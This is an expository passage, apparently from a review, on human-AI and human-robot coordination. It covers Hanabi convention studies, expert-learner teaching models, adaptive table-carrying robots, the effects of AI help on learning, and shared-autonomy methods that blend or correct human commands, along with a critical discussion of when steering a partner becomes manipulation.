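The test partners have not played with people, and all the human games come from players who use one published family of conventions. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* tested agents with real strangers instead. In that 2022 experiment, two agents trained with human data did better overall with unfamiliar human partners than human experts did, though each expert had played for more than 500 hours. The experts did clearly better than the agents when their partner was another expert. These subgroups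 included few games, but the pattern suggests that the experts' skill depended partly on having partners who shared their conventions.

### What people think of their AI partner

A team can score well while the human dislikes the partnership. In a 2021 experiment, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two partners, without telling them which was which. One was an agent trained by other-play, and the other, SmartBot, followed hand-written rules based on common human conventions.

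Scores with SmartBot and the other-play agent did not differ significantly ($p = 0.71$), but people preferred SmartBot on seven of the eight comparison questions, including trust and how well they understood the agent. The exception was mental workload. One person scored a total of 70 points with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot, yet expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Another complained of the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

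The 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play agent much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. The experiment had too few participants to show that the two partners were equally good, but it does show that a high score was not enough to make people like a partner.

In the much larger 2025 follow-up by Siu and colleagues, 241 people each played four games with one partner and four with another, from a set of eight partners. The researchers analysed the last three games with each partner. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings, so the earlier result does not mean that people dislike learned partners in general.

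Participants in 2025 gave SmartBot and the other-play agent similar teamwork ratings, whereas those in 2021 had shown a clear preference. Differences in experience could explain the discrepancy, since the novices in 2021 had also rated the two about equally, and most of the 2025 participants came from a university's general subject pool.

The team's score predicted the ratings only weakly. The correlation was 0.35, and excluding the partner that moved at random lowered it to 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Obvious blunders seemed to matter more. Participants could press a button when a move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the AI played a card, the available information had already shown that the card would not fit.

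The researchers estimate that if an agent discarded cards already known to be playable in one percentage point more of its moves, its teamwork rating would fall by 9 points out of 35. This is an extrapolation, because only the random player made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves. People may also have disliked these agents for other reasons.

Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that only look irrational, or explaining such moves beforehand. If the agent avoids them, the team does worse whenever the odd-looking move is the best one. Hanabi does not allow explanations during play, but a web agent can write a sentence about why it chose the more expensive ticket, so it has less reason to avoid a good move that looks odd.

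### Hints that people can act on

Fukushima and colleagues measured how far people go beyond the literal content of hints. For every card played, they calculated the literal probability of failure, as in the example with the red 2. They then subtracted the actual failure rate from the average of these probabilities and called the difference the convention gap.

The data came from 425 human-only games by 155 players on hanab.live, and from 2,040 games in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based AIs, chosen at random for each game. Eger and colleagues built the AIs in 2017. Outer gives informative hints. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular next action from the human. Full does the same and also tries to infer what the human's hints are meant to prompt it to do.

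| People playing with | Failures predicted from literal content | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

People took similar literal risks with all three AIs, but when they played a card right after a hint, the play failed 30.8% of the time if the hint came from Outer, compared with 7.6% for Full and 8.3% for Intentional.

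Outer's hints ruled out 39% of the remaining possibilities across the human's hand, slightly more than the roughly 36% for Full and Intentional. But only 43.5% of the cards Outer's hints pointed to were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional. A partner who treats a hint as an invitation to play will therefore try to play an unplayable card more often with Outer. An AI meant to help the human on their next turn should choose a message by the action it is likely to prompt, as well as by how much it reveals.

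Two people supplied 53% of the human plays in the games with AIs, and the median participant played only two games. The difference remained without those two people. It also appeared among people who had played with Outer and one of the other AIs, whose average gap was 16 to 20 points larger with the other AI.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. If the gap lasts in a fair game where the players have no outside information, the partner's choices must therefore have revealed something more. This does not prove that the two shared a convention, because a partner who tends to point to playable cards also produces a gap.

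Programs can also produce large gaps. When agents trained by off-belief learning played with copies of themselves, the gap grew from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. The higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier based on the literal information, but their failure rate fell from 6.3% to 2.4%.

People can also make mistakes by reading more into a hint than its literal content. They sometimes played cards that no hint had pointed to. With human partners, these plays failed only 22% of the time, compared with the 69% expected from the literal information alone. With the AIs, they failed 84% of the time, more than the expected 72%. People may have taken the timing or absence of a hint as a signal the AI did not intend. A user who finds a form field blank after a web agent's turn may likewise assume that the agent left it blank on purpose.

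## Teaching or leading a partner who can improve

Letting a weaker partner practise sharp positions can slightly hurt the team's results now but improve them later. An AI can make the same kind of trade-off by using its own turn to demonstrate a good choice.

### An expert and a learner at the slot machines

Stone and Kraus (2010), in *To Teach or not to Teach?*, reduce this trade-off to a small game. An expert and a learner, who cannot talk to each other, take turns pulling one of three slot machine arms, and the team's score is their combined winnings. Only the expert knows each arm's average payout, and the learner can pull only the two worse arms. The learner sees every payout, including the expert's, and always pulls whichever of its two arms has the higher average so far.

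The expert's best arm has true average $\mu_*$, the middle arm $\mu_1$ and the worst arm $\mu_2$. If the worst arm happens to look better than the middle arm in the learner's record, the expert can pull the middle arm, hoping that a high reward will lead the learner to switch to it. Pulling the best arm would teach the learner nothing, because the learner cannot use that arm.

Suppose each has one pull left and the expert goes first. If the expert takes the best arm, the learner then pulls the worst one, and the team expects $\mu_* + \mu_2$. If the expert demonstrates the middle arm, the payout persuades the learner with some probability $\eta$, and the team expects $\mu_1 + \eta\mu_1 + (1-\eta)\mu_2$. Teaching is therefore better when

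$$\eta\,(\mu_1-\mu_2) > \mu_*-\mu_1$$

The left side is the chance $\eta$ of changing the learner's choice times the resulting improvement. The right side is the average reward the expert gives up by demonstrating an arm other than its best one. Suppose the expert's best arm averages 10, the demonstrated arm 9, and the arm the learner would otherwise choose 5. The expert then gives up 1 by teaching and gains $4\eta$ on average, so it should teach if $\eta$ is above 1/4.

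In Stone and Kraus's example, the learner has seen one payout of 6 from the middle arm and one of 7 from the worst. A demonstration of the middle arm must pay more than 8 to raise its average above the worst arm's. If it has a 50% chance of doing so, the team's expected payout is 16 with teaching and 15 without.

They prove that, however many rounds remain, the expert should never pull the worst arm, and should never demonstrate the middle arm when the learner is about to pull it anyway. The expert also should not teach while either of the learner's arms is untried, because the learner tries new arms first whatever the expert does.

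Having more rounds left does not always favour teaching, even though the learner has longer to use the lesson. *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with arms that yield a reward of either 1 or 0. The expert should teach with two rounds left and with five up to at least sixteen, but not with one, three or four. In another example, teaching is right with one round left and wrong with two. It is wrong with two because the learner will almost certainly discover its mistake when it next pulls the worst arm, so the expert would give up reward to teach something the learner is about to find out anyway.

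No simple rule covers all these cases, but an algorithm can find the best choice by working backwards from the last round. Its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of rounds. Teaching is seldom the best choice. In one game of 15 rounds, it was best in only 1,300 of the 81,600 situations the algorithm solved.

The expert in these games knows exactly how the learner will react to each payout, whereas a human learner, such as a club player, forgets, experiments and draws wider lessons from a single example. An AI that can talk may also be able to use a sentence in place of a demonstration that sacrifices some payout. The proofs still suggest that a sensible default is to demonstrate only what the partner is able to do and would not have done anyway.

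### Leading a partner in steps

Stone and colleagues also consider a partner who reacts to the AI's behaviour instead of learning from payouts. The AI and the partner act at the same time, and the partner always chooses the best reply to the AI's previous action. The table gives the team's points per round.

| | Partner's action 1 | Partner's action 2 | Partner's action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's action 1 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
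| AI's action 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| AI's action 3 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair starts out habitually playing action 1, which earns 25 points a round, although they could get 40. If the AI switches straight to action 3, the team gets 0 in the next round and 40 from then on. If the AI goes through action 2 first, the team gets 10, then 33, then 40. Compared with getting 40 in every round, including the starting round, the direct switch loses 55 points and the gradual route loses 52.

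The gradual route depends on a partner who reacts quickly. If the partner responds to the AI's last three actions instead of only the last one, every intermediate stage takes longer and the jump loses slightly less reward. Finding the best route becomes NP-hard when the partner's memory is longer than one action.

### A robot that insists or gives way

People differ in how readily they follow a lead. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, studied a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The job goes better if the robot faces the door, because its forward sensor can then detect the doorway. A person who does not know this may want to turn the table the other way. If the two turn in opposite directions, the table does not move.

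The researchers use a bounded-memory model of the person, who follows one plan at a time, here clockwise or anticlockwise, and remembers only the last few steps. At each step, the person switches to the plan the robot has mostly been following with probability $\alpha$, their adaptability, and otherwise keeps to their own. Someone with $\alpha = 0$ never switches, and someone with $\alpha = 1$ switches at once. The model also allows a small chance of a random action.

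The robot starts by assigning equal probability to adaptabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A person with adaptability $\alpha$ insists on their own plan with probability $1-\alpha$, and the robot uses this to update the five probabilities by Bayes' rule. Ignoring random actions, one refusal to follow the robot changes them to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which lowers the expected adaptability from 0.5 to 0.25.

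To see how this estimate affects the robot's choice, suppose the better position is worth 20 and the other 15, and each step of disagreement reduces both values by 10%. If the robot insists for one more step and then gives way to the person, the team's expected value is $0.9\,(20\alpha + 15(1-\alpha))$. This is more than the 15 from giving way now if $\alpha$ is above one third. The robot would therefore insist at first and give way after one refusal. The real planner considers more future steps and what a disagreement will reveal about the person.

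In the main experiment, 69 people worked with a simulated robot online by clicking buttons and watching videos of the table turning. All had initially preferred the worse position. Each worked with one of three robots. The fixed robot always turned the table towards the better position, so nobody could finish in any other position. The cross-trained robot swapped roles with the person for a round to learn their preference. The adaptive robot used the model.

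With the adaptive robot, 57% of people switched to the better position, compared with 26% for the cross-trained robot ($p = 0.036$). People rated the adaptive robot more trustworthy than the fixed one ($p = 0.048$) and about as trustworthy as the cross-trained one. Their satisfaction with the adaptive and fixed robots did not differ significantly.

The trust result is only just statistically significant, and participants did not lift a real table. The 57% performance figure is only the share of people who accepted the robot's plan, because the researchers decided in advance which position was better.

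The length of the person's memory in the model mattered. In a pilot with a memory of one step, the person and the robot sometimes kept switching sides. When the person returned to their own plan, the robot wrongly treated this as agreement with its previous action. This happened in 23% of cases, and the main experiment used a memory of three steps.

The robot's giving way also had a lasting effect. When 43 people repeated the task and the robot reset its estimate, only 13% of those who had insisted on their own way the first time switched. They trusted the robot more than before, but they were also more confident in their own way. Another 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted with the table, 79% insisted again. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

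The robot had, in effect, taught these people that insisting works. A planner that treats each task separately does not count this cost.

### What constant help does to the partner's skill

The person carrying the table only had to accept a different plan, but a partner who needs to learn a skill has to practise it. If the AI makes the moves for them, they can lose that practice.

A three-month experiment tested this with more than 200 chess learners (PYMNTS, *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help*). Students played against an engine matched to their level, and an app automatically alerted everyone at critical positions (Poulidis, *Research platform overview*). One group could also ask the app to reveal the move. That group gained 30%, compared with 64% for students who had only the automatic alerts (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Does AI Assistance Undermine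 Learning?*). INSEAD Knowledge reports that the students who could ask knew they were relying on the help too much, yet used it more and more.

Unrestricted help also harmed learning in school mathematics. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave high-school students access to GPT-4 during practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that, among roughly 1,000 students, practice scores rose by 48%, but scores on a later exam without AI were 17% lower than those of students who had practised without it. A version of GPT-4 that guided students instead of answering freely avoided most of the loss.

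Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 adults. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for most of the problems. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three more problems. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

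| Final three problems | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but equally weak people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. The second experiment excluded people based on a test taken before the practice, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in that experiment.

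How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. But people chose how to use it, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

The same pattern appears in Connect Four and Othello. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* that players who thought aloud to an assistant later did better alone (correlation 0.36), while those who asked it for the solution did worse (−0.22). These results are also correlational, and stronger players may have more thoughts to share.

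Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after a session of about 15 minutes, so their results cannot show a lasting loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a longer-term trial by Barcaui (2025), in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. It also describes an experiment in which ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites another study that found no later decline, and warns against treating the short-term results as proof of durable skill loss.

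AI can also improve a person's skill if it leaves the work to them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that training with chess computers raised players' Elo ratings by roughly 11 points a year. The computer replaced the opponent, and the player still had to find every move. The paper also describes a three-month experiment in which AI improved patent lawyers' drafting while they had access to it. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than the control group.

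Help also makes a partner's skill harder to judge. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people systematically did worse without AI afterwards than their performance with it had suggested. An AI that plans to hand over a difficult position should therefore estimate its partner's skill from moves the person made without help.

### Withdrawing help gradually

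Teachers often start with plenty of help and remove it as the learner improves. *From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026) tested this in training for chest compressions, using visual guidance and physical feedback. Right after training, people who had received full help throughout were slightly more accurate on compression depth than people whose help had faded (0.818 against 0.785). At a later test, the group whose help had faded did significantly better on both depth and rhythm, so testing only right after training would have led to the wrong choice of method.

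Help can also vary from one state to the next. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, studied learner drivers whose commands a computer blends with those of an expert controller. The setting is shared control, but the method addresses a question that also arises in turn-taking, namely where the learner should do more of the work. For each state $s$, they estimate how much better the learner does from there with help than without:

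$$D(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,\ \text{with help}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,\ \text{alone}]$$

Here $R$ is the task reward. They rescale this difference to a number $\phi(s)$ between 0 and 1, which they treat as a measure of how much the learner can learn there. If $\beta$ is the normal weight on the expert's commands, the method reduces it to

$$\beta'(s) = \beta\,(1-\phi(s))$$

For example, with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\phi = 0.5$, the expert's weight falls to 0.4. The planner also searches for routes through such states, scoring each by a weighted sum of its average $\phi$ and its task reward.

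The method is based on the idea that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone, but the formula does not fully capture this idea. The difference is also large in states where the expert controller succeeds easily and the learner is helpless, so the method would withdraw help where the learner is least able to manage alone.

The researchers tested 60 people in simulated racing and parking, with unassisted attempts before and after practice. In racing, lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with constant help, but they improved most when people practised alone. Drivers using the new method had fewer than half as many collisions as those who practised alone. In parking, the new method had a clear advantage mainly when the car started at an unfamiliar angle, and constant help led to even fewer collisions during practice than the new method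 did.

Only ten people practiced with each method on each task, and they were tested right afterward. The results suggest that the method is most useful where mistakes have serious consequences. A learner on a real racetrack needs some protection, while a club player can lose a practice game without harm, so the AI can let them play the difficult positions.

Any rule for withdrawing help also needs evidence that the learner is improving. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) points out that the usual rule assumes the learner responds, which an AI tutor cannot count on. In alternating control, the partner's moves provide this evidence, as long as the AI lets the partner make enough of them.

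### When steering becomes manipulation

All these methods try to change what the partner does, sometimes against the partner's wishes. The related paper *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that guides people "sometimes against the human's own preference" while keeping their trust. Such guidance may be objectionable even if the result is good for the team.

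A demonstration at the slot machines involves fairly little deception, because the payouts are real and a learner who knew why the expert had pulled the middle arm would have no reason to discount them. Still, the expert aims to improve the learner's choices rather than its understanding. If a lucky streak has led the learner to the correct arm, the expert's best policy does not correct the false impression the streak created.

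The table-carrying robot is a harder case. It had a good reason for its plan, but when a person disagreed, they saw only a message saying that they had tried to turn the table in a different direction. The robot then insisted if the person seemed likely to yield and gave way if they did not. The outcome therefore depended on the person's stubbornness rather than on who had the better reason. An accommodating person who wanted to see the doorway for themselves would have ended up following the robot's plan.

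The robot could have explained that its sensor needed to face the door, or let people discover its limits. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between revealing what it can do and taking the best action given what the person currently knows. Revealing its abilities changes the person's behaviour by informing their decisions.

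One test of whether an AI steers a person acceptably is whether the steering would still work if the person knew how and why the AI was doing it. This is a better test than high trust ratings, because people may also trust a robot that has successfully misled them. A truthful demonstration passes, but an AI that exploits a driver's false beliefs about accidents when it could correct them probably fails.

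Withholding help can override a person's choice, even though it doesn't deceive them. The chess students kept asking for moves although they knew it was bad for them. If they agreed to limited help before the game, an AI that refuses is following their own plan. Without such an agreement, it is deciding for them that learning matters more than winning. Steering a driver into difficult corners is reasonable in a driving lesson, but someone driving to work has not asked for a lesson, and neither has a web agent's user who only wants the form sent.

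## Repairing the partner's moves

A user who has typed a date in the wrong format may just want the agent to correct it. If the agent checks each entry before the website receives it, the agent can correct the date at that point. If the date is already in the form, the agent can retype it on its next turn.

### Before or after the move takes effect

The assistant can repair a move before it takes effect only if it sees the move in time and can change it. When a person steers a robot arm through a computer, the computer can alter each command before it reaches the motors. In pair Go and tag-team chess, a partner's move stands once played. In hand and brain chess, the brain can narrow the hand's choice beforehand but cannot change the move.

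A partner needs only another turn to repair a move afterwards. Strict alternation guarantees that turn, although in chess the opponent moves before it comes. If a fair coin decides who makes each of the team's moves, the junior has a one-in-eight chance of making the next three, so a repair may come too late. The assistant may have to ask for a turn if the human decides who acts. If the assistant decides, it can act at once, but taking a turn that belonged to the human would be an override.

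Some moves cannot be undone. An agent can clear a field in a form but cannot take back a form it has submitted, so it may have to send a correction to limit the damage. Even when a move can be undone, undoing it may not be the best repair. In the earlier chess example, suppose that moving the knight back is worth 0.58 to the team if the club player leaves it there, but 0.46 if the player sends it out again. Guarding the pawn with a rook is worth 0.54 either way. Moving the knight back is better only if the player would repeat the mistake less than one time in three. A player who does not see why the knight was moved back is more likely to repeat it.

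### Blending two commands

Most methods for repairing moves before they take effect come from shared autonomy in robotics, where researchers often call the person the pilot and the assistant the copilot. These methods are mainly for sharing control, but the same formulas can work in turn-taking if the person's move is held for a check first.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe assistance as a mixture of two commands. The robot predicts the person's goal from their movements and works out its own command $P$ for reaching that goal. It then combines $P$ with the person's command $U$:

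$$a = (1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

The robot carries out the output command $a$. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the person's input has no effect. Values in between share control, while a jump to 1 trades control by overriding the person's command.

The weight usually depends on how confident the robot is in its prediction. In an earlier experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, used the rule

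$$c = \max(0,\; 1 - d/D)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the person's tracked arm position to the predicted target, and $D$ is the distance at which confidence $c$ reaches zero. They compared two ways of turning confidence into a weight. Timid help increases with confidence up to a limit and never takes over completely. Aggressive help takes full control as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

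A robot that uses the same weight for all directions of movement can give too much help in one direction and too little in another. It can avoid this by using a separate weight for each direction.

### When the robot corrects a correct move

Blending fails when the robot predicts the wrong goal. Suppose a person wants a bottle 50 cm to the right of the robot's hand, and a box stands 10 cm to the left. The person correctly moves their arm right at 5 cm per second, and the robot's hand would normally copy the movement. But the robot assumes the person wants the object nearer to their arm position, which is the box.

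With $D = 50$ cm, the robot's confidence in the box starts at $1 - 10/50 = 0.8$. Its own command is to move left at 5 cm per second, so the blended speed to the right is

$$5(1-\alpha) - 5\alpha = 5 - 10\alpha$$

If timid help has a limit of $\alpha = 0.3$, the hand still moves right, but at only 2 cm per second. If aggressive help takes over whenever confidence is above 0.3, the hand moves left and reaches the box after two seconds. The person's arm has to travel 20 cm, which takes four seconds, before the bottle is nearer and the robot changes its prediction. From then on, both commands point right.

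| Help | Position of the robot's hand after 4 seconds | Time to reach the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 cm to the right | 10 seconds |
| Timid | 8 cm to the right | 12.4 seconds |
| Aggressive | 10 cm to the left, at the box | 16 seconds |

These times assume that the hand stops at the box without knocking it over. The error would last longer if the robot measured distance from its own hand instead of the person's arm, because each movement towards the box would then make the robot more confident that the person wanted the box.

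The 2012 experiment used a similar arrangement. Eight students moved their arms to steer a robot called HERB towards the farther of two objects. In half of the tasks, HERB helped them towards whichever object was nearer to their arm position, which at first was the wrong one. These tasks took 30.1 seconds longer on average than those in which HERB helped them towards the right object, and tasks took significantly longer with aggressive help than with timid help.

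When HERB pursued the right object in a hard task, however, aggressive help was faster for every participant, and they all preferred it. The right amount of correction therefore depends on both how hard the task is for the person and how likely the robot is to be wrong. The experiment had only eight participants, so it is better evidence for this pattern than for the exact times.

### Keeping several goals in mind

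Instead of committing to one object, a robot can choose an action that is useful for several. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), give each possible goal a probability and update it from the person's commands. The robot then chooses the action with the best average value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_g P(g)\,Q_g(s,a)$$

Here $P(g)$ is the probability that the person has goal $g$, and $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ if that is their goal. The method takes the state, the person's commands and a list of possible goals, and outputs a robot action that assists the person. The person keeps steering while the robot assists, so the two share control.

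For example, suppose moving towards the box is worth 10 if the person wants the box and 4 if they want the bottle. Moving towards the bottle has the reverse values, and moving forward between them is worth 8 in either case. If the robot gives the box a probability of 60%, the three actions have expected values of 7.6, 6.4 and 8, so it moves forward. It turns towards the box only when that probability is above two-thirds. A method that always pursued the most likely goal would turn at 51%.

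Planning exactly under this uncertainty is usually too slow, so hindsight optimization evaluates each action as if the robot will learn the true goal immediately afterwards. As a result, it assigns no value to an action that would only help the robot find out what the person wants. When people control a robot remotely, the method still gets them to their goals faster and with less input than predicting one goal and acting on it.

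The main weakness, as with a list of partner types, is that the person may want something not on the list. The robot can limit the damage by returning full control to the person when none of the listed goals explains their commands. The person can then demonstrate the new goal for next time.

### The nearest acceptable action

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a copilot that works without a list of goals. The copilot takes its sensor readings and the person's command as inputs and learns by trial and error how good each action is. Part of its reward is fixed in advance, such as a penalty for tilting, and the rest depends on whether the attempt achieved what the person wanted. Because people steer towards their goal, the copilot can learn to use their commands as clues to that goal.

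The copilot discards actions that are much worse than the best one, then takes the remaining action closest to the person's command $a^h$:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'\,:\;Q'(s,a')\,\ge\,(1-\tau)\,Q'(s,a^*)} f(a', a^h)$$

The function $f$ measures similarity, $a^*$ is the best action, and $Q'$ is an action's value minus the value of the worst action in that state. The tolerance $\tau$ runs from 0, where the copilot always takes the best action, to 1, where it always accepts the person's command.

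The researchers tested the method in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Each command combines steering (left, right or off) with the main engine (on or off), and similarity is the number of parts that match. Suppose the person steers left with the engine off, and the copilot gives the six possible actions these values:

| Action | Value ($Q'$) | Parts matching the person's command |
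|---|---|---|
| No steering, engine on | 10 | 0 |
| Left, engine on | 7 | 1 |
| Right, engine on | 6 | 0 |
| No steering, engine off | 3 | 1 |
| Left, engine off | 2 | 2 |
| Right, engine off | 0 | 1 |

With $\tau = 0.4$, an action needs a value of at least 6, so only the three actions with the engine on remain. The copilot switches the engine on but keeps the person's steering. With $\tau = 0$, it would also have cancelled the steering.

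Twelve people played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot. With the copilot's help, all twelve landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. They also landed at the right place more often than the copilot did alone, but crashed more often. Participants found the copilot useful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and thought it slowed the descent too much in order to keep the craft steady.

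In a second test, four people flew a real drone that had to land on a pad with its camera facing a chosen object. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object to face. Whenever the person pressed a key, the copilot carried out that command unchanged, and otherwise it flew by itself. The method is normally used to share control, but here the person chose when to trade it. People typically turned the camera towards the object first and then let the copilot land. They succeeded more often than when they flew alone, but they could hand over the part they found hard, so the test provides little evidence about correcting individual commands.

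A copilot can also learn to correct the wrong kind of mistake. One simulated pilot steered towards the landing site but ignored gravity. It landed successfully in 46% of rounds with a copilot trained for it, but in none of 100 rounds with a copilot trained for a pilot that reacted slowly. As in tag-team chess, an assistant has to account for the kind of mistakes its partner makes as well as how many.

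### The smallest correction that prevents a crash

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, train a copilot that knows nothing about the person's destination. Its inputs are the state and the person's command $a_h$, and its output is a correction $a_r$, called a residual. The vehicle carries out the sum $a_h + a_r$, so the two share control. Training looks for the smallest average correction that still achieves a minimum standard $d$:

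$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_r\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad J > d$$

Here $J$ is the expected total of a reward that penalizes crashing and leaving the area. A copilot trained only to avoid crashes could cancel every command and keep the vehicle still. Penalizing large corrections discourages this. During training, the weight on safety rises while $J$ is below $d$ and falls once $J$ is above $d$.

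The researchers trained the copilot with models that imitated novice players, including their mistakes. They then compared it with a placebo that changed nothing, without telling participants which was which. In Lunar Lander, 16 people using the copilot landed successfully about 90% of the time. The same copilot also helped them fly to targets in mid-air, a task it had not been trained for.

The results were weaker when another 16 people flew a simulated drone. Crash rates fell significantly for 11 of them, but success rates rose significantly for only seven. The copilot often steadied the drone by overriding people's commands, and they ran out of time. In one simulation, a copilot reduced a slow-reacting pilot's crash rate from 23% to 1%, but the pilot's success rate also fell from 68% to 6%. The formula keeps corrections small on average, but a single correction can still be large enough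 to cancel the command.

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies residual corrections to object handling. The person supplies the broad motion, and the copilot adjusts the robot's alignment and contact with the object. The copilot is trained in simulation with a stand-in for the human that looks up what people did in similar recorded situations. Training rewards the copilot for completing the task, so it has no incentive to keep the robot still. However, designers must specify the task in advance, which Schaff and Walter's method does not require.

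### Correcting a command by adding noise

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into realistic examples. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, use one to turn a person's command into something closer to what an expert might do. They train the model on successful demonstrations with the goals removed. At each moment, the copilot then takes these steps:

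1. It receives the state and the person's command $a_h$.
2. It adds random noise $\epsilon$ to get $\sqrt{w}\,a_h + \sqrt{1-w}\,\epsilon$, where a smaller $w$ means more noise.
3. It uses the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, given the current state.
4. It sends the resulting command to the robot.

The forward diffusion ratio, $\gamma$, determines how much noise the copilot adds to the person's command. With little noise, the result stays close to the command, mistakes included. With a lot of noise, the result looks expert but no longer reflects what the person wanted. Control is shared at intermediate settings, but at $\gamma = 1$ the copilot has effectively taken over. In one simulation, the pilot always aimed for the left of two goals. The copilot helped it get there at moderate settings, but near $\gamma = 1$ the attempts divided evenly between left and right.

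The researchers tested the method in two versions of the spacecraft game and on a real robot arm, which people steered through a video feed.

| Task | People | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing the spacecraft | 17 | 1.8% | 32.4% |
| Flying the spacecraft to a target | 17 | 17.1% | 34.7% |
| Placing a ring on one of two posts | 14 | 89% | 100% |

In the arm task, help also cut the average attempt from 209 control steps to 144. In the landing task, people still crashed 61% of the time with help. The two experiments had different participants and practice periods, so this crash rate does not show that the method is worse than the residual copilot.

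Correction can also worsen the performance of a partner who does not need it. In a simulated task, an expert pilot pushed a block into the correct one of two zones 99% of the time alone but 94.7% of the time with the copilot. The method assumes that the demonstrations include what the person wants to do. If they do not, it may shift an unusual but correct command towards a more familiar one.

Removing noise in many steps can be too slow for a robot that needs several commands a second. *FlashBack* (2025) speeds up shared autonomy with a consistency model, a related type of model that can remove the noise in one or a few steps. Even with faster correction, the right $\gamma$ still depends on the person and the task.

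All these methods normally need a person at the controls. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) instead have the person and the robot trade control. Before each attempt, their system chooses either a person or an automatic controller to do the whole task, weighing the time a person would spend on the task against the time they would spend recovering the robot if it failed. The person repairs the robot's mistakes afterwards, rather than the robot filtering the person's commands.

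### How much control people want

People do not always prefer the help that gives the best results. In Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 experiment, some participants preferred timid help on easy tasks even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Preferences generally followed completion times, but the correlation was only 0.66. *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019) cites earlier work in which users preferred blending to hindsight optimization, although the latter chose better actions.

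Two earlier experiments had seemingly conflicting results about how much help is best. In one, aggressive help was better, while in the other, by Kim and colleagues, users of an assistive robot preferred manual control. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the difference to the difficulty of the tasks. The spacecraft experiments fit this explanation. Most people could hardly land the craft alone, and they rated the copilots of Schaff and Walter and of Yoneda and colleagues above unaided control for helpfulness and trustworthiness. People seem more willing to give up control when they cannot do the task without help.

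People also differ in how much control they want. Someone who uses a robot arm to eat may value steering it themselves more than finishing the meal sooner, and measuring only success and speed would not capture this. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* describes a study in which people with and without spinal cord injuries gave spoken instructions to adjust how the robot shared control with them. This lets users choose how much speed to give up for control, but they can choose well only if they can tell what the robot is contributing.

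### Silent and visible repair

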